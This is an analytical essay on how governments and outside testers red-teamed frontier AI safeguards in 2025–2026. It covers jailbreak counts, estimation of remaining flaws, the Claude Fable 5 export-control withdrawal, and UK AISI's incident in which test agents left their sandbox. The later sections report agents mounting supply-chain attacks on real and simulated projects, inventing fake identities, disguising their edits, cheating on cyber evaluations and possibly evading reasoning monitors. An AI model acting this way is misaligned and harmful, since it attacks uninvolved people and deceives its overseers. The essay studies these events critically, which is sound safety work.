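The unconfirmed findings are probably accurate. The institutes publicly recommended the companies' posts and would have had good reason to object if the posts had misdescribed their work. Several findings are also embarrassing to the companies, and companies rarely invent such facts about themselves. Omissions are a bigger worry. In the GPT-5 system card, for example, OpenAI wrote that CAISI and AISI had both evaluated the model's safeguards, but the section on government testing describes only AISI's safeguard findings.

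The most favourable judgement also comes secondhand. OpenAI wrote that, in AISI's view, the safeguards had become substantially stronger during the work. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. AISI didn't repeat this in its own September post. Its Trends Report later described a similar improvement in the best-defended systems but didn't name OpenAI.

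### Does a fixed flaw make a system safe?

In the ChatGPT Agent system card, OpenAI claimed that with its safeguards in place, users "cannot cause severe harm" through the routes it had studied. It based this claim partly on having fixed flaws that outsiders had found. It also acknowledged that someone might discover new universal jailbreaks after release.

The commentary *ChatGPT Agent*, in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, objects that fixing the flaws testers find doesn't show how hard it is to find the next one. If testers find seven flaws and the company fixes all seven, the system is better, but it may still have two flaws or two hundred.

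OpenAI published only the total number of attacks AISI found, seven over four rounds, and not the number found in each round. A falling count, such as four, two, one and none, would suggest that AISI was running out of flaws to find, but the count could also have risen, for example from one and one to two and three. AISI reportedly thought that attacks became harder to find, which points towards a falling count, but OpenAI did not publish the hours spent on any round.

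Another approach is to have two teams search separately and estimate the total number of flaws from how many both teams find, much as ecologists estimate fish populations. Suppose two testers each find ten ways past the cooking chatbot's safeguards. If five are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 10 / 5 = 20 flaws, of which the testers have found 15. If only one is the same, the estimate is 100, of which 81 are still unknown.

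CAISI and AISI both attacked Anthropic's classifiers, so someone could in principle make this calculation. But Anthropic reported their findings together, so outsiders can't see which flaws both institutes found. The institutes also share attacks, as they did in the Sonnet tests, and some flaws are easier for everyone to find. Both increase the overlap and so make the estimated total number of flaws too low.

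The best argument for the cycle is that a good fix can stop attacks nobody has tried yet. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming into an older half and a newer half, then trained a classifier on the older attacks and on variations written by a language model. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took under an hour and evaluating it another hour or two, although Anthropic warned that deploying one could take days.

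This is encouraging, but the newer attacks came from the same red-teaming effort as the older ones, so they were probably similar in style. The fix also made the classifier wrongly block more harmless questions, with the share rising from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced biology questions. Repeated fixes of this kind may make a product safer but unusable for biologists. Anthropic thought more harmless training examples would solve this problem. It also expected some future attacks to get around this kind of repair completely.

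Flaws remained after the 2025 fixes. In February 2026, UK AISI reported an automated attack that beat leading deployed classifiers.

Anthropic had never claimed that its classifiers were flawless. In the same safeguards report, it predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would generally be available for at most one day in every five to ten. This is a better claim than "our safeguards are robust" because it could be shown to be false. The share of days depends on how often such jailbreaks appear and how long each one lasts. Anthropic expected that it could often fix a flaw by adjusting its classifiers within one to ten days. The prediction would allow at most one new jailbreak every 50 to 100 days if each lasted ten days, or one every five to ten days if each lasted a day.

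The government tests don't show whether the prediction held, because neither Anthropic nor the institutes published when testers found flaws and when the company fixed them. The jailbreak that forced a restructuring seems to have needed Anthropic's slower kind of repair, which the company expected to take weeks to months. But it would have counted against the prediction only if somebody had made it public during that time.

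OpenAI relies more on detecting and banning attackers. AISI set off so many warnings while developing its late attacks that, according to OpenAI, a real attacker would eventually have lost their account. OpenAI had some evidence for this, because when it sent two days of red-teaming traffic through its enforcement process, its staff reviewed and banned every active tester. AI Lab Watch doubts that bans will be effective. Attackers can try opening more accounts, though OpenAI says it has measures against repeat offenders. A bigger gap is that most warnings come from the trial and error of developing an attack, which someone using another person's finished jailbreak can skip.

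## Claude Fable 5: tested before release, withdrawn three days later

The 2025 government tests did not show how well a repaired system would hold up once the public could attack it. Claude Fable 5 is the most closely watched case so far. Anthropic launched it on 9 June 2026 and said that testers had found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of red-teaming before the release. On 12 June the US government forced the model offline over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered trivial.

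The stakes were unusually high because anyone who fully bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would get the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with its cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations that defend important software. It is very good at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts on one set of flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8, the best Claude model the public could use until then.

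In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. A probe monitored the model's internal activity in every conversation and passed anything suspicious to a separate classifier, which helped decide whether to block it. As a precaution, the classifiers also blocked some low-risk work, which Anthropic called the "safety margin". Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing the model now largely because it felt more confident in the safeguards.

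In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. In the system card, it predicted that the classifiers would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

### What the outside testers found

Anthropic wrote a set of tasks for the testers, such as exploiting a flaw, creating ransomware or taking over a target computer. It chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failed attack was probably due to the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill. Most of the outside testers used these tasks, and many of them attacked Opus 4.8 protected by a close copy of Fable 5's safeguards.

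| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single questions, and partial success on longer tasks |
| Gray Swan's public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Gray Swan's private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About ten days, plus earlier work | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, but nothing universal |
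| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreak on a ransomware task |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not published | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no task completed |
| An unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No compliance with harmful single requests |
| US government | Not published | Not published | Not published |

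Anthropic is the source for all these results. AISI's account is the closest to first-hand, because the system card reproduces the institute's own wording, including its caveats. Anthropic summarized the other testers' results. Its statement of 12 June listed the US government among the pre-launch testers, but the system card's section on attacks against the safeguards contains no findings from any US agency.

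AISI's result is also the most worrying. Within a few hours, its red team had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of a longer attack using tools. AISI couldn't yet reliably get it to finish such an attack, and was still working on this when Anthropic released the model.

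AISI warned that these were interim results from a compressed period of testing. It also warned that the hours were not comparable with its figures for other systems, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks. The difference between Fable 5's "few hours" and the seven hours for Model B in the Trends Report therefore doesn't show that the safeguards had got worse.

The unnamed partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single requests, even with 30 public jailbreaks, while AISI got answers to single requests in an afternoon. The results probably differ because AISI's team developed a new attack and the partner tried old ones, which developers can train against.

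Gray Swan's bounties gave Anthropic its largest number of attack attempts, but participants, unlike paying customers, couldn't automate their attacks through the model's programming interface or go back a step after the system blocked them. Anthropic's own automated attacker could go back a step, and it got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short, mostly simple cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. This is good evidence of progress, though it comes from the company's own test.

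### How many hours, and on what?

Anthropic's figure of "thousands of hours in total" covers testing by the US government, AISI, private firms and its own staff. The outside hours it itemised add up to far less. Anthropic estimated about 1,000 hours for the public bounty, and 10a Labs spent 20. Trajectory Labs and AISI reported days instead of hours, and they add perhaps 100 or 200 hours more unless their teams were large. The rest must have come from testers whose hours Anthropic didn't publish, including its own teams, the US government and participants in the private bounty.

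Quartz (2026) reported that the US government, AISI and third parties had done the thousands of hours of red-teaming, but didn't mention that Anthropic's staff had also taken part. A reader would reasonably have concluded that outsiders had done all of it.

Anthropic also dropped one of its own qualifications. At launch it wrote that outside firms had failed to find a universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks", and that AISI had made progress towards one. In the statement three days later, it wrote that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, without mentioning the kind of task or AISI's progress. The omission matters because AISI's jailbreak already worked on single questions in more than one area of cyber offence. AISI didn't specify in its published summary how many areas the jailbreak covered, so it's unclear whether it was universal for single questions.

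The shorter claim is defensible, because a model that answers questions about hacking is less dangerous than one that carries out the hack. But a customer who read only the later statement would have thought the safeguards had performed better in the tests than they did.

### The directive

At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received the government's letter, an export control directive of the kind normally used to keep sensitive technology from going abroad. It barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export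 controls on advanced AI.

The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) relayed reports that officials had found ways around the safeguards. Anthropic later said that the finding came from researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud business, and that the government then learned of their report.

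Officials gave their side over the weekend, focusing mostly on Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and the company had refused to fix it (James, 2026, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). The government feared that the cyber abilities of Fable and Mythos would reach "people who shouldn’t have them". A senior official said the company's recklessness in dealing with the problem had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

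Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this to happen through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

Besides the Amazon report, there was a separate public claim of a jailbreak that week. Anthropic examined the examples behind it and told SecurityWeek that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Opus 4.8 takes over when the classifiers block a request, so an attacker can easily mistake the weaker model's answer for a successful jailbreak.

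### Was the jailbreak minor?

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the Amazon researchers achieved. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic's main defence was that other models could do the same. It reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws described in the report. It also said that eight models could write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon researchers could have got the same results from a product already on sale.

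This is a strong argument about the harm done by this particular report, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because the result depends on the software the researchers chose. Even if other public models can find the flaws in the report, the jailbreak might also expose flaws that Mythos 5 can find and other public models can't. Anthropic could have tried the same jailbreak on software containing such flaws and published the result. It wrote that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but described no test of this kind.

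The demonstration code is harder to dismiss than the flaws. Anthropic's later list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block exempts finding flaws that other widely available models can find, but it has no such exemption for developing exploits. On a plain reading, code that shows how to exploit a flaw is at least partly prohibited, yet Anthropic placed the whole jailbreak in the safety margin. The company's first statement, on 12 June, described the model identifying minor flaws and didn't mention the code.

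Anthropic can reply that the label matters less than the consequences, and that code a small model can write is no threat. Its draft severity scale follows this reasoning, so finding Log4Shell today scores zero. That seems a sensible way to decide which problems to fix first. But Anthropic drew up the scale after the withdrawal, and the government had not agreed to it.

The government's worry also makes more sense if officials cared more about the model behind the safeguards than about the flaws described in the report. A small flaw in Fable 5's safeguards might, with more work, give access to Mythos 5, while the same flaw in Opus 4.8's would give access only to Opus 4.8. There was reason to take this seriously, because before launch AISI's red team had turned a jailbreak for single questions into one for longer tasks in about two days.

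### Could any model have passed?

Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new one. Evidence from outside testers supports this. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it attacked, so a rule requiring safeguards that cannot be bypassed would have excluded all of them.

The security firm 0DIN made a similar point with its own figures. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 11 jailbreaks the firm already knew about worked on Fable 5 on its first day. From the same collection, 91 had worked on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because the shutdown cut testing short, and the counts don't show how serious the jailbreaks were. 0DIN also sells security services, so it benefits from attention to jailbreaks. But 0DIN published the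 result itself, without Anthropic choosing the words, and the result points to the same improvement between models as Anthropic's automated attacks.

The directive left Opus 4.8 on the market, although 0DIN counted roughly eight times as many working jailbreaks for it as for Fable 5. This would be reasonable if the government aimed to remove the model that was most dangerous once jailbroken, but not if it aimed to remove the one that was easiest to jailbreak. Officials can consistently accept weak safeguards on a less dangerous model and demand much stronger ones on a more dangerous model. But no safeguards are perfect, so officials would still need to decide what level of protection is enough, and no government or company had set that level before the launch.

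Sacks's complaint implies a more modest standard, under which a developer must promptly fix any jailbreak the government reports. Anthropic could meet that standard, and eventually did. In June it answered that this jailbreak wasn't serious enough to treat as an emergency, so the two sides disagreed more about severity than about whether safeguards can be perfect.

Withdrawing the model also had security drawbacks. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described the dilemma that the same tools help both attackers and defenders. Mythos 5 also went offline, although Anthropic had already restricted it to defenders. Defenders were the first to regain access to it, after the government approved its return to a set of US organisations on 26 June.

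### The return, and what CAISI did

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 began returning the next day, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the behaviour in the Amazon report. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, a figure that most coverage repeated.

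That 99% figure covers only one technique and doesn't show how often the classifier would stop other jailbreaks or modified versions of this one. Anthropic didn't publish the number of trials or who ran them. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have even odds of success after 69 tries. Anthropic says the attempts that get through may yield some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

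Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, on top of a safety margin that was already larger than for any earlier model. It didn't say how much more often, so outsiders can't judge whether the fix was narrowly targeted or made the classifier more likely to flag any similar request.

CAISI's role is surprisingly unclear, given that it belongs to the department that imposed the controls. Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This secondhand account doesn't include the hours spent testing, the success rates or a description of what the researchers tried.

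Anthropic also didn't say when CAISI tested the old safeguards. CAISI may have tested them before the launch, in which case the Commerce Department withdrew a model whose safeguards its own experts had already examined and apparently thought well of. If the testing took place during the shutdown, the department may have acted before consulting those experts. Anthropic's posts don't mention CAISI having any role in the decision to impose the controls, and the directive seems to have been based on the Amazon report rather than a government evaluation.

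As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with company staff working alongside the testers. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to share each new safeguard so they could test it independently. These promises extend the voluntary approach of an executive order President Trump had signed on 2 June. Anthropic did not promise to let the testers publish their findings.

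By September, Anthropic had relaxed its position on some of the behaviour that started the dispute. According to its system card, the successor model, Fable 5.1, has safeguards that aim to block the same risky exchanges as before but allow some discovery of flaws in source code, as Anthropic had already done with Claude Opus 5. This fits the company's view that finding flaws was never the dangerous part. Anthropic may also have been responding to how quickly other models had caught up, since it judges how dangerous an ability is by what attackers can already get elsewhere.

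### Did the jailbreak refute the claim?

In the cooking chatbot example, the owner wants to keep cake recipes from getting out, and to be safe also blocks pancakes, which some people eat for breakfast. The owner announces that no tester has found a method that unlocks desserts in general. Three days later, a customer extracts a pancake recipe. The announcement is still true because it didn't cover single recipes, and pancakes were blocked only as a precaution.

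If the customer's method also works on cheesecake, tiramisu and everything else on the menu, the customer has a universal jailbreak, and the pancake just happened to be the first thing they asked for. The owner can't tell from one recipe whether the method works only on pancakes or on everything, so they have to try it on the whole menu.

Anthropic's claim held up in the same limited sense. As Anthropic describes it, the Amazon researchers' jailbreak was narrow, unlocking one borderline kind of work. The researchers also found it after the launch, so it couldn't contradict a statement about what testers had found before then. But the evidence that the jailbreak was narrow comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in that conclusion. The company had already given its testers a list of offensive tasks. Publishing how many of those tasks the jailbreak unlocked would have shown how narrow it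 was much better than listing other models that could find the same flaws.

The line between narrow and universal jailbreaks is also blurry. The system card describes universal jailbreaks as unblocking most or all cyber tasks at once, and task-specific ones as allowing a particular task, so a jailbreak that worked on a third of the tasks would fit neither description. An attacker who wants to break into a single company may not need a universal jailbreak, because they could combine a few narrow ones, one for each step. Anthropic's severity scale lets assessors raise the score of jailbreaks that work together.

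The prediction that the classifiers would hold up for several days against top experts is easier to test, and it did less well. AISI needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions. The card doesn't make clear what Anthropic meant by "hold up". If it meant resisting any useful jailbreak, AISI had refuted the prediction before Anthropic published it, and the evidence is on the next page of the card. If it meant resisting a universal jailbreak for long tasks, the prediction survived AISI's first two or three days, and on 30 June Anthropic said that nobody had yet found one.

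The episode showed that a model can withstand thousands of hours of testing and still have embarrassing jailbreaks in its first week. The pre-launch claim was easy to misread as ruling this out.

### What hours without a find can show

A rough calculation illustrates how reassuring it is when a search finds nothing. It doesn't estimate Fable 5's real weaknesses.

The lowest reading of "thousands" is 2,000 hours. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance that they find none in that time is e^(−2,000*r*). This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/2,000, or one find every 670 hours. At any higher rate it would be below 5%, so 3/2,000 per hour is a 95% upper bound on the rate.

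After launch, many more people attack the system. If 2,000 people, about as many as entered Gray Swan's 2025 competition, spent five hours each, the total would be 10,000 hours. At the upper bound of 3 finds per 2,000 hours, they would find an average of 10,000 × 3/2,000 = 15 universal jailbreaks. So even if testers find none in 2,000 hours, the public could still find up to about 15.

The true rate could be much lower than the bound, but even at a tenth of it, the public would make 1.5 finds on average, with about a 78% chance (1 − e^(−1.5)) of at least one. Testers would need to search for 30,000 hours without success to bring the upper bound down to one expected find in 10,000 hours of public attack.

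The calculation assumes that the rate is constant and that the public is as skilled as the testers and attacks the same target. None of these assumptions is quite true for Fable 5. AISI's attack improved as the team built on its earlier work, so later hours were probably more productive than early ones, and stopping after two days may have missed the most productive period. Most members of the public are much less skilled than AISI's red team, which makes 15 too high. But the bounty's participants mostly attacked Opus 4.8 without being able to automate or rewind, so some of their hours were less productive than an hour with the real product. Monitoring could also catch attackers before they finish, which is partly why Anthropic began keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days.

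Counting only the 1,000 or so hours of the public bounty, which Anthropic actually itemised, would double the upper bound to 30.

The public bounty produced two narrow jailbreaks in about 1,000 hours, so at the same rate 10,000 hours of public attack would produce about 20. Two is a small sample, and the data are compatible with anything from 2 to about 70. Even at the low end, under the same assumptions, someone was likely to find a narrow jailbreak soon after launch. Anthropic had the figures to predict this on 5 June, a week before the directive.

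## The UK institute between August and October 2026

In July 2026, AISI tested several models, including Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5. During a routine cyber test, agents running on Mythos 5 acted against real people on the internet, and AISI paused its riskiest cyber work for about two months. In the last days of the pause, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute. AISI still tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and the results cast doubt on one of OpenAI's main claims about the model.

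### Agents that left the test

AISI was comparing an older and a newer cyber range, which are simulated computer networks where an AI agent has to find a protected piece of data. It tested seven models in 122 runs across the two ranges. To see the most the models could do, it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, going back to 25 July.

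In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, inserting malicious code into software that other people rely on. It invented several people to press one of the software's maintainers to accept the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, and one left public notes offering to collaborate, which later agents found and used. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

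Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and the other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of bounds (21%), compared with one of Sol's 35 (3%) and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. The 21% probably overstates how often a fresh Mythos 5 agent would do this, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, and most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort.

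AISI accepted part of the blame. It had misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so the agent wrongly treated the task as impossible to solve within the rules. Some agents with correct instructions misbehaved too, so this can't be the whole explanation. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was watching the runs live. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

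A warning had come on 21 July, a week before the alert, when the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving strangers, but in both cases the agent looks for a route the testers didn't intend.

It's unclear whether Mythos 5 understood that the people were real, according to the institute's technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. The institute published a follow-up on the model's reasons on 23 October.

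Other organisations also lost control of tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) described the incident AISI disclosed on 4 August as part of a growing string, and AISI later cited others involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The incident still meant that AISI's own safety claims needed outside checking. AISI said it intended to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review.

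### What a pause at the tester does

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had made three changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. It tightened its controls on internet access, so testers must now justify giving an agent any access. It added real-time monitoring that can block an agent's actions. It began designing tests on the assumption that a capable agent may exceed its instructions. AISI called this the first phase of the work in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, and said it could resume "most" evaluation activity that week.

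AISI's pause did not delay any releases, because developers don't need its approval. Drug companies, by contrast, would have to wait to sell new drugs if their regulator stopped work for two months. When AISI stops testing, developers still release models, but those models go through one fewer check.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about five weeks after AISI had stopped the July runs. It was the first model OpenAI judged to have reached its "Critical" level of cyber ability. OpenAI defines a model at that level as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. AISI had therefore paused its riskiest cyber tests while OpenAI was preparing the model for which they mattered most.

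AISI examined Astra before release, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that the institute had limited time and couldn't complete its agentic tests of how well monitors can oversee the model. The pause is a likely reason for the unfinished tests, though the card doesn't give one. OpenAI named the security firm Irregular as the outside tester of Astra's hacking ability. AISI's own report on that subject also covers a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so it came out well after Astra's launch.

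The pause covered only the highest-risk cyber evaluations, not work such as attacking safeguards against biological misuse. But a safety pause of this kind will tend to affect the most capable models most, because they are the ones that are dangerous to test.

AISI's new monitoring also depends partly on the developers. The institute planned to monitor its cyber tests by reading summaries of the reasoning a model writes before it acts. When AISI tested Astra, OpenAI's interface often failed to supply these summaries, and up to 80% were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. AISI warned that this could undermine the monitoring.

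AISI might now learn less than it used to, even from complete summaries. Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of AISI's samples, compared with 48% for Sol, so it may be better able to keep incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning. AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but hadn't tested whether the model would do so.

### Astra in a simulated version of the incident

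AISI based its main test of Astra on the recent incidents. Each scenario gave the model a difficult cyber challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the response to every action Astra took, including responses from websites and the people who ran the software projects, so AISI could safely test whether Astra would attack outsiders.

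Astra often attacked simulated projects that had nothing to do with the challenge. It wrote malicious code for them and created fake identities to get the code accepted. Sometimes it first made harmless contributions to build trust.

OpenAI included a summary of AISI's results in the system card on release day. AISI published its own 32-page report 25 days later, on 28 September, and *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) set out the main rates.

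| Published in | Model | Original instructions | Clearer limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | GPT-6 Astra | 60 of 499 runs (12%) | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| AISI's report | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% of runs | Not given |
| AISI's report | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% of runs | Not given |
| AISI's report | GPT-5.5 | None, on a smaller set of tests | Not given |
| AISI's report, the ten scenarios most likely to trigger attacks | GPT-6 Astra | 26 of 50 (52%) | 4 of 49 (8%) |

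The two overall rates for Astra, 12% in the card and 29.2%, are surprisingly far apart. The card's figure seems to cover a range of malicious actions, while the 29.2% counts only completed supply-chain attacks, which should be rarer, so a stricter definition in the card can't easily explain the gap. AISI probably used different scenarios for the two figures. Neither rate estimates how often Astra would take such actions in ordinary use, because AISI designed the scenarios to elicit them.

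The comparison between models is more informative. Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Sol completed them more often than GPT-5.5, but the GPT-5.5 result is less certain because it comes from a smaller test set.

Clearer instructions helped a lot. In the card's figures, ruling out the internet more explicitly cut the rate by a factor of 30. In the ten most provocative scenarios, telling the model plainly that anything unlisted was out of scope cut it by a factor of about six. The second estimate is rough, because 4 attacks in 49 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 19%. Clear instructions are an easy precaution for people who use such agents, but they don't always work, and some users will forget to give them.

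In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to go out of bounds, Astra's reasoning discussed the limits of the task every time, so overlooking them doesn't explain its attacks either. It tried to get permission in 81% of cases, but according to Constantin, the only reply it could get was an automatic one that left the decision to Astra. In 27% of cases it went ahead anyway, sometimes after noting that no human had written the reply.

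The user couldn't have given Astra permission to attack a stranger's software project, so leaving the matter to Astra's judgement didn't permit the attack. A human contractor who did the same because of an automated reply would be in serious trouble. Leaving a task to Astra's judgement could reasonably count as a kind of permission when the task affects only the user.

### Why AISI switched the classifiers off

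AISI ran these tests with Astra's cyber classifiers off, so the results describe the model's own behaviour rather than the product's. In the cooking chatbot example, suppose customers ask for dinner ideas and the chatbot adds an unrequested pudding recipe in 120 of every 1,000 conversations. If a classifier catches 95% of these recipes, customers will see one in only 6 of every 1,000 conversations, but a test with the classifier off would still find 120.

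AISI measured only the first kind of number. To estimate the risk from the public version of Astra, AISI would also need to know how often the classifiers catch this behaviour. OpenAI also monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers use it with tools, which should catch some of the attacks that get past the classifiers. It would be a large mistake to read 29.2% as the chance that a customer's agent will attack someone.

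Testing only with the classifiers on would have the opposite problem. The owner of the cooking chatbot might run 100 conversations, see no puddings, and conclude that the chatbot had learned to leave them out. The mistake would become obvious only when the classifier failed or someone used the chatbot without it.

People do use models like Astra without classifiers. AISI did so in its July tests, and two of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from GPT-5.6 Sol running without them. After the incident, AISI warned that harm may come from agents working in internal research or with privileged access, as well as from customers who misuse public products. The Astra result is more directly relevant to internal research and privileged access than to an ordinary ChatGPT account.

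### Did Astra know it was a simulation?

The main objection to the test is that Astra may have realised it was in a simulation. This possibility came up often in its reasoning, and it sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If Astra attacks outsiders only when it correctly concludes that they don't exist, the test is much weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world. AISI accepted this and began follow-up experiments.

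However, a model that attacks only what it treats as simulated is still dangerous if it mistakes something real for a simulation. AISI pointed out that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had labelled real parts of their surroundings as simulated and then acted outside their permitted limits.

GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in both the July incident and the simulation, which allows a very rough check on the simulation. It went out of bounds in one of 35 runs on the real internet (3%) and completed attacks in 6.3% of simulated runs. The tasks were different, and one case in 35 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, but the two figures are similar, which is mildly reassuring about the simulation. There is no such check for Astra.

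### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI's main response was already in the system card when AISI's report came out. The company deserves some credit for having published AISI's summary, including the fake identities and the 60 attacks, where its customers could read it. But it also listed, among the most important facts about the launch, that Astra was better aligned than Sol and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope".

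Readers of the card couldn't tell that AISI's results suggested the opposite. The card's summary of the supply-chain test gave rates only for Astra, so 12% could have been an improvement on Sol. AISI published the comparison in its own report, more than three weeks after customers had started using the model.

OpenAI had evidence for its claim. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and simulated how Astra and Sol would each have continued them. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking or getting around security controls, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI's test also has the problem that models can notice they are being tested. Astra's reasoning mentioned this in 9.6% of the simulations and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out the cases where either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer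 serious flags than Sol.

Both results can be true. OpenAI measured mostly ordinary programming, where serious misbehaviour was very rare for both models. AISI measured what a model does when it is stuck on a hacking task and could proceed by forbidden means. Astra may be more careful in everyday work and also more willing, or more able, to mount an elaborate attack when nothing else works. If so, "better aligned" is too broad a description of OpenAI's findings, and "better behaved on ordinary coding tasks" would have fitted both sets of results.

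On 9 September, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations, adding that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. The card's change log lists no revision in reply to AISI's report. The next entry, dated 29 September, records a new appendix on always-on agents powered by Astra.

Gooding objected in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out independent findings that the system card included. Gooding was writing for Socket, which sells protection against such attacks and so has an interest in drawing attention to them. But the omission matters, because far more people read an announcement than a long technical document.

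### The White House request

While AISI was repairing its test systems, it was losing access to new models. Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1, the successor to the model behind most of the July incident. On 25 September, Kelly reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

The pause might help explain the Mythos 5.1 omission, since AISI couldn't run its riskiest cyber tests at the time and Anthropic would have gained less from submitting the model. Another guess is that pressure from Washington began before it became public.

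The wider hold is easier to explain, because the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes its justification: "Because they're American companies". A Reuters story, published by Deccan Chronicle as *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), added that officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

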